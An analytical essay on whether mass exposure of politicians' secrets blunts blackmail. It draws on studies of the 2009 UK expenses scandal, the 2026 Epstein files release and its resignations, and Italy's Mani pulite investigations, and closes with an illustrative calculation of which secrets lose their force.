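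Some claims were ridiculous, such as Peter Viggers's for a floating duck house and Douglas Hogg's for having his moat cleaned. Others looked like fraud. Several MPs had repeatedly switched which home counted as their second, so that taxpayers paid for improvements to both, and some had claimed interest on mortgages they had already paid off. Within two years, four former MPs were in prison for false accounting.

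After an official audit, 389 people who had served as MPs since 2004 were told to repay money, up to £42,000 each. Many of these demands concerned missing paperwork, but improper claiming was still about as widespread as a secret among legislators can be.

### What the voters did

To find out whether voters punished individual MPs at the general election of May 2010, Eggers and Fisher (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and the UK Parliamentary Expenses Scandal*, compared the results in 485 English seats. They measured each MP's part in the scandal in four ways:

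- the total the MP had claimed for a second home in the previous two years;
- the amount the audit told the MP to repay;
- the share of news stories about the MP that mentioned expenses;
- whether the MP's claims fitted a list of abuses, such as switching homes for profit or claiming over £5,000 for gardening.

The 119 highest-scoring MPs on each measure counted as implicated. MPs implicated by news coverage or by the list of abuses got about 1.5 percentage points less of the vote than similar MPs who were not. The total claimed and the amount to repay made no clear difference.

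Voters had said they would punish implicated MPs much more than they did. Two months before the election, 38% told pollsters that they would vote for another party if their own party's candidate had been implicated. Eggers and Fisher calculate that an implicated MP would have lost almost 20 points if voters had followed through.

Larcinese and Sircar's *Crime and punishment the British way* used a different measure and also found a small effect. They counted articles in seven newspapers that named an MP and contained the word "expenses" in the three months after the leak, and adjusted for how often the papers had mentioned that MP beforehand. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage, roughly the step from an average MP to a heavily reported one, lowered the vote of an MP who stood again by 0.92 points. It made no measurable difference to the MP's chance of re-election.

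These losses could have been small because mass exposure had made the scandal ordinary. Eggers and Fisher's comparison with earlier scandals offers a rough check on this explanation.

| Scandal | Who was exposed | Vote loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| British "sleaze" allegations, 1997 | 24 Conservative candidates | 1.2 (money), 1.4 (sex) |
| British expenses, 2010 | Hundreds of MPs | 1.5 for the implicated |
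| US corruption allegations, 1968–1978 | Individual members of Congress | 6 to 11 |
| US House bank overdrafts, 1992 | Hundreds of members of Congress | About 4 for 100 overdrafts |

The 1997 election is the closest comparison, because it took place in the same country under the same voting system. Far fewer people faced allegations that year, yet they lost slightly fewer votes than the implicated MPs of 2010. If mass exposure had made scandal seem ordinary, the loss in 2010 should have been smaller than in 1997. A simpler explanation for both results is that British voters mostly choose a party and give little weight to the candidate.

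The American figures fit normalization better, because members of Congress who shared a scandal with hundreds of colleagues lost less than those accused individually. But overdrawing an account at the House bank broke no law and cost taxpayers nothing, so voters also had less to be angry about.

Both British studies compare MPs with one another, so they can't detect a change that affected all of them equally. For example, some voters may have turned against every established politician. In 2010 the two largest parties won 65.1% of the vote, their smallest combined share since the 1920s.

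Having to repay money does seem to have become ordinary. The audit asked 389 people to repay, so a demand for repayment hardly singled anyone out, whereas claiming for a duck house did. Or voters may simply not have read the audit. Either way, by 2010 an MP with a badly documented claim had less to fear from exposure than one who had claimed a small sum for something absurd.

### Why so many careers ended anyway

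At the election, 152 MPs did not stand again. Larcinese and Sircar found that 65 had announced they were leaving before the leak, and 87 retired or lost their party's nomination after it.

Voters could not have removed nearly so many. If an MP loses 1.5 points of the vote and all of it goes to the runner-up, the MP's majority falls by 3 points, so only MPs with majorities below 3 points lose their seats. If, say, one in ten of the 119 implicated MPs had such a small majority, about 12 would have lost their seats on election day because of the scandal.

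Parties had good reason to remove implicated MPs before voters did. Eggers and Fisher found that voters punished these MPs but did not clearly punish the party if it fielded a new candidate, so a leader could protect the party by replacing the MP. In marginal seats, heavy news coverage of an MP's expenses reduced the party's chance of holding the seat by more than 28 percentage points. That estimate rests on fewer seats than the other estimates, and Larcinese and Sircar found no such effect across the country.

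If the MPs who would have lost the most votes were the ones who left, the vote loss among those who stayed also understates the damage exposure could do. On 13 May 2009 Viggers said that he had always scrupulously observed the rules. About a week later, after his claim for a duck house became public, he announced that he would not stand again.

The two studies disagree about how many retirements the scandal caused. Larcinese and Sircar found that a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage made an MP 5.8 percentage points more likely to stand down. Coverage didn't predict retirements announced before the leak, which suggests that it caused some of the later ones. Eggers and Fisher found that only the total an MP had claimed clearly predicted retirement. They suggest that the biggest claimants left because stricter rules would amount to a pay cut.

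The difference may come from the dates. Eggers and Fisher counted every MP who did not stand in 2010, including those who had decided to leave before the scandal, which would tend to hide an effect. Larcinese and Sircar separated those MPs from the ones who decided later, but they counted articles until early August 2009, and some of those articles must have been about an MP's decision to leave, which would exaggerate the effect. The scandal probably drove out a good number of the 87, but some would have retired anyway.

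Exposure also affected MPs unequally. Newspapers gave female MPs more coverage than men with similar claims, and the same amount of coverage was more likely to make a woman stand down. Rebellious MPs were less likely than loyal ones to leave under the same pressure, perhaps because they were popular locally or more willing to defy their party.

A blackmailer's power depends on what the target fears. An MP in a safe seat could expect to be re-elected in 2010 and still fear the party leader. Mass exposure may have increased that fear, because each leader wanted to punish a few MPs publicly. A party can't expel everyone who has broken a rule, so it expels the worst offenders, and the harm to each MP then depends on how their secret compares with those of other MPs.

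### Three million pages about one man's acquaintances

Epstein was a financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor. He died in prison in 2019 while facing new federal charges. His associate Ghislaine Maxwell is serving a 20-year sentence for helping him abuse underage girls. After his 2008 conviction, Epstein stayed in touch with politicians, royalty, academics and business leaders in many countries.

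The Trump administration promised to release the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein and then went back on the promise, so Congress passed the *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2025). The act, which Trump signed on 19 November, gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its unclassified records in a "searchable and downloadable format". The department could hide victims' identities but could not withhold anything because of "embarrassment, reputational harm, or political sensitivity". It also had to send Congress a list of every official named in the released files, whatever the reason for the mention.

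The Department of Justice missed the deadline. By its own count, it published more than 3 million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images on 30 January 2026, bringing the total to nearly 3.5 million pages.

An ordinary reader could not get through the whole release, but a search engine or a language model could. If each page cost as much to read as an Enron email did in May 2025, reading the release would have cost about $21,000. If costs then fell 13-fold a year, it would have cost about $4,000 by the end of January, which a group of hobbyists could raise.

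Volunteers quickly built public tools. EpsteinWiki's *The Epstein Accountability Board* links to an AI that answers questions about the files, a reverse image search, a collection of faces, and Epstein's messages laid out like an email inbox. Another site, the Epstein Fallout Tracker, follows 1,171 people. It isn't clear how much these tools added to the work of journalists and political opponents. The first prominent resignation came the day after the January release, so somebody found damaging material within hours.

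### Who lost a position, and for what

More than twenty prominent people resigned in the month after the files were released, according to Deseret News (2026). Some had only kept in touch with Epstein. Miroslav Lajčák resigned as national security adviser to Slovakia's prime minister over photos, emails and text messages that showed the two were in contact after Epstein left jail. Lajčák said that communicating with a sexual predator "does not make him a sexual predator". Fortune (2026) reported that nobody had accused him of wrongdoing.

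Others faced suspicions about their own conduct in office. Peter Mandelson, a veteran Labour politician, had once called Epstein "my best pal". Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, dismissed him as ambassador to Washington in September 2025 over earlier revelations. The new files suggested that Mandelson, while a minister during the 2008 financial crisis, had passed market-sensitive information to Epstein. They also suggested that he and his husband had received payments in 2003 and 2004, which Mandelson said he did not recall, according to Axios' *Inside Epstein's efforts to influence global elites* (2026).

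*Arrests and resignations* (Alsaker, 2026) reports that British police arrested Mandelson and Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, in February 2026 over allegations that they had shared confidential information. In Norway, police charged the former prime minister Thorbjørn Jagland with aggravated corruption. An arrest or charge doesn't prove a crime, and the allegations against these three men mainly concern public office rather than sexual abuse.

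| Person | Known or alleged link | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Miroslav Lajčák, Slovakia | Messages and meetings; no accusation of wrongdoing | Resigned, 31 January 2026 |
| Peter Mandelson, Britain | Friendship; allegedly passed on official information | Lost ambassador's post, September 2025; arrest, February 2026 |
| Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, Britain | Friendship; settled a lawsuit with one of Epstein's victims; allegedly passed on official information | Lost titles, October 2025; arrest, February 2026 |
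| Morgan McSweeney, Britain | None of his own; took responsibility for Mandelson's appointment | Resigned as Starmer's chief of staff, February 2026 |
| Thorbjørn Jagland, Norway | Close contact from 2011 to 2019; suspected corruption | Charge, February 2026 |
| Larry Summers, United States | Personal ties | Left OpenAI's board and stepped back from teaching, November 2025 |
| Leon Black, United States | Paid Epstein more than $150 million | Stepped down as head of the investment firm Apollo before the files came out |
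| Donald Trump, United States | Past relationship; a House committee said testimony confirmed he was not involved | Remained president |

Axios' *The powerful people who have been fired, ousted* (2026) is the source for the details on Summers, Black and Mountbatten-Windsor's titles. McSweeney lost his job over somebody else's friendship.

These consequences are hard to reconcile with the idea that exposing many people makes each case ordinary. Contact with Epstein was fairly common among the powerful, yet in Europe it could still end a career quickly. But most of the people in the files faced no visible consequences. Even the 1,171 people on the tracker, who include staff and victims as well as politicians, greatly outnumber those known to have resigned.

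Shapiro (2026), in *Epstein files fallout takes down elite figures in Europe*, and Alsaker both observed that the reaction was much weaker in the United States. A likely reason is who had the power to remove the people exposed. A European prime minister who wants to limit the damage can dismiss an ambassador or accept an adviser's resignation, while an American president can normally wait for the next election. The number of people exposed can't explain the difference, because Americans and Europeans could read the same pages. But Americans had known about some of the links for years, and several people had already faced consequences for them.

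American voters also kept some interest in the Epstein files. Between early September and the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates and their supporters aired more than 350 different advertisements that mentioned Epstein, according to Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026). Some attacked opponents for taking donations from his associates. Campaigns evidently thought the subject could still hurt people nine months after the main release, though this doesn't show that the advertisements changed votes. Trump had also dismissed his attorney general, Pam Bondi, in April, partly because of how she handled the files.

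Exposure also hasn't always led to a full investigation. By September 2026, officials in Poland, Norway, Latvia, Britain and Germany were saying that the US Justice Department had not answered their formal requests for help, according to Raw Story's *Trump's DOJ ghosts five European nations hunting Jeffrey Epstein's global network* (2026). Someone named in the files may therefore remain under suspicion for a long time without a court convicting or clearing them.

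### Victims and bystanders

The release badly harmed some of the people it was supposed to help. A lawyer for several of Epstein's victims said the department had missed thousands of redactions and exposed the names of nearly 100 women. In one document, the name of a girl he had abused appeared 20 times. An email listed 32 child victims with only one name blacked out, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia, All Oversight Democrats, Demand Answers* (2026).

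In December 2025 more than a dozen survivors had already complained to Congress that the department had failed to hide some identities in the first batch, as Axios' *Epstein survivors criticize DOJ for failure to release all files* (2025) reported.

The Republican-controlled House committee thought the department had probably made these mistakes because it was rushing. More than 500 lawyers and other reviewers sorted through over 6 million records, according to Axios' *DOJ concludes Epstein files review with release of 3.5 million records* (2026). That is about 12,000 records per person, and the law had been in force for only ten weeks. The committee also described claims that reviewers had blacked out too much elsewhere and hidden the names of alleged accomplices.

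People with no part in Epstein's crimes could suffer as well. The department included everything the public had sent to the FBI, and warned that some of it might be fake. Many records also lacked context or corroboration, as Scripps News' *DOJ releases millions of Epstein records, many lacking context or corroboration* reported. A search for a name can't distinguish an accomplice from a driver, a dinner guest, or someone accused in an anonymous tip. The Epstein Fallout Tracker puts victims, staff, celebrities and perpetrators in one searchable list, with a label for each. EpsteinWiki warns that appearing in the files proves nothing, but an employer or neighbour may see the name without reading the warning.

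A leak of a parliament's mail would probably harm even more bystanders. People write to their representatives about illnesses, debts and immigration cases, and a politician's private messages contain the secrets of spouses, children and friends. Even if publishing everything protected officials from blackmail, the harm to these other people would make it a terrible way to do so.

### Do people get tired of scandals?

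Scandals could also lose their effect through repetition over many years. In *Do Scandals Matter?* (2023), the political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus compares US scandals involving presidential administrations, governors and members of Congress from 1972 to 2021. He finds that politicians have become more likely to survive them in recent decades, though the pattern differs between offices.

This fits the muted American reaction to the Epstein files, but it isn't strong evidence that scandals have become ordinary. Over the same period American politics became much more polarised, so voters had more reason to keep a disgraced politician of their own party rather than let the other side win. The British expenses scandal shows the same effect. In *Partisanship and Electoral Accountability*, Eggers (2014) found that voters punished implicated MPs less where more was at stake between the parties.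 Larcinese and Sircar found that voters were also less likely to believe an MP of their own party had done anything wrong.

Staffan Kumlin and Peter Esaiasson's *Scandal Fatigue?* (2012) tested fatigue more directly, using elections in Western Europe from 1977 to 2007. Scandals became more common in election campaigns over that period, and their effect on people's satisfaction with democracy faded. But the study measured people's view of the political system, and voters who are no longer shocked by politics in general can still reject a politician caught stealing, so it doesn't show how much an individual politician had to fear.

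Even for an individual politician, voters' fatigue with scandals weakens blackmail only if the politician fears how voters will react. A minister who fears her husband's reaction to an affair can still be blackmailed, because he will be just as angry even if newspapers have reported fifty other affairs.

### Italy, where everybody was doing it

The strongest evidence against normalization comes from Italy. In February 1992 police in Milan caught Mario Chiesa, a Socialist who ran a care home for the elderly, taking a bribe from a contractor. Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader, dismissed him as a lone rogue. Chiesa then began talking to prosecutors, and the businesspeople and politicians he named in turn named others. The investigations, known as *Mani pulite* ("clean hands"), soon reached the leaders of the governing parties.

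Craxi tried to defend himself by presenting irregular funding as normal. In July 1992 he told parliament that much of the parties' funding was irregular or illegal. He challenged any party leader to swear otherwise, and none did. In April 1993 the lower house refused to let prosecutors pursue most of the charges against him, and a crowd outside his hotel in Rome threw coins at him. He moved to Tunisia in 1994 to escape the courts and died there.

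The parties did no better. The Christian Democrats, who had been in every government since the war, won almost 30% of the vote in 1992. The party dissolved in January 1994, and its main successor won about 11% that spring. The Socialists fell from nearly 14% to about 2%.

Corruption was one of several reasons. The end of the Cold War had removed the fear of communism that kept many voters loyal to the Christian Democrats, and a new law changed the electoral system in 1993. Voters also had new parties to choose from, including one that the media owner Silvio Berlusconi had founded only months before the election. British voters had no comparable new party to choose, and 86% of people polled in 2009 said that all the parties were equally bad on expenses.

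Italians had suspected for decades that their politicians took bribes. In *Legislative Malfeasance and Political Accountability* (2010), Eric Chang, Miriam Golden and Seth Hill found that Italian voters generally re-elected deputies suspected of crimes until the early 1990s, when they suddenly stopped. The researchers attribute the change largely to the press, which had begun to report such cases much more heavily. So voters who had tolerated corruption as a general suspicion turned against it when the news reported names, sums and confessions every day.

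Arrests also led to more arrests. A politician who had taken a bribe depended on the silence of whoever had paid it, and every arrest gave the people who had paid bribes another reason to confess first. With more people involved, there were more witnesses, so each guilty person was less safe.

### Which secrets lose their force

A simple calculation can separate secrets that mass exposure weakens from those it doesn't. The harm from exposure, H, consists of damage to reputation, which shrinks when many others have done the same thing, and other harm, such as prosecution or divorce, which does not. In the earlier example, obeying reduces the chance of exposure by 0.4 but harms the official by 12 units, so it is worthwhile only if H is above 30. Suppose the damage to reputation falls by three quarters when a secret becomes common. The numbers are illustrative.

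| Secret | Damage to reputation | Other harm | H when rare | H when common | Better choice when common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper but legal expense claim | 60 | 0 | 60 | 15 | Refuse |
| Affair hidden from a spouse | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50 | Obey |
| Bribe | 40 | 60 | 100 | 70 | Obey |

Mass exposure most easily weakens blackmail over minor rule-breaking. An old message about smoking cannabis, an exaggerated résumé or a badly documented expenses claim matters mainly because it makes one politician look worse than the rest. An affair loses only part of its force, though it may lose nearly all of it if the official's spouse already knows. Crimes with victims probably lose very little. Contact with a known abuser is harder to classify, since it could be harmless, yet Lajčák lost his post over it.

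Prosecution can become less likely when many people are guilty, because prosecutors have limited time. Only four former MPs went to prison within two years of the expenses leak, though most of the other MPs it exposed had not committed crimes. In Italy, magistrates kept prosecuting despite the number of people implicated. An official hiding a bribe would have to guess whether prosecutors would do the same.

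But all of this applies to secrets that have come out, and a blackmailer keeps them hidden. Suppose 200 members of a parliament of 500 are having affairs and a blackmailer knows about all of them. If the public knew too, each affair might get a day of news coverage. While the affairs stay secret, each of the 200 may believe that theirs is one of only a few and would cause a sensation. The blackmailer can then threaten each of them with the harm that exposure would do if affairs were rare.

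That advantage shrinks if the blackmailer keeps carrying out threats. Suppose a secret would do 100 units of reputational harm, and each similar exposure reduces the harm from the next by 5%. The remaining targets are better off obeying until the 24th exposure, which lowers the harm from about 31 (100 × 0.95^23) to about 29 and makes refusing the better choice. A blackmailer could expose one or two people as a warning and stay well below that limit, and a group that wanted only six votes would have no reason to expose 24 people.

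Officials could try to learn how common their secrets are without publishing them. A parliament might survey its members anonymously and announce only the totals, so that a member with an undeclared debt would learn, for example, that sixty colleagues had one too. The survey would have to be anonymous, or it would create a list a blackmailer could use. Members might also lie, and a member who knew that sixty colleagues had debts still wouldn't know how voters would react to the first one named in the newspaper.
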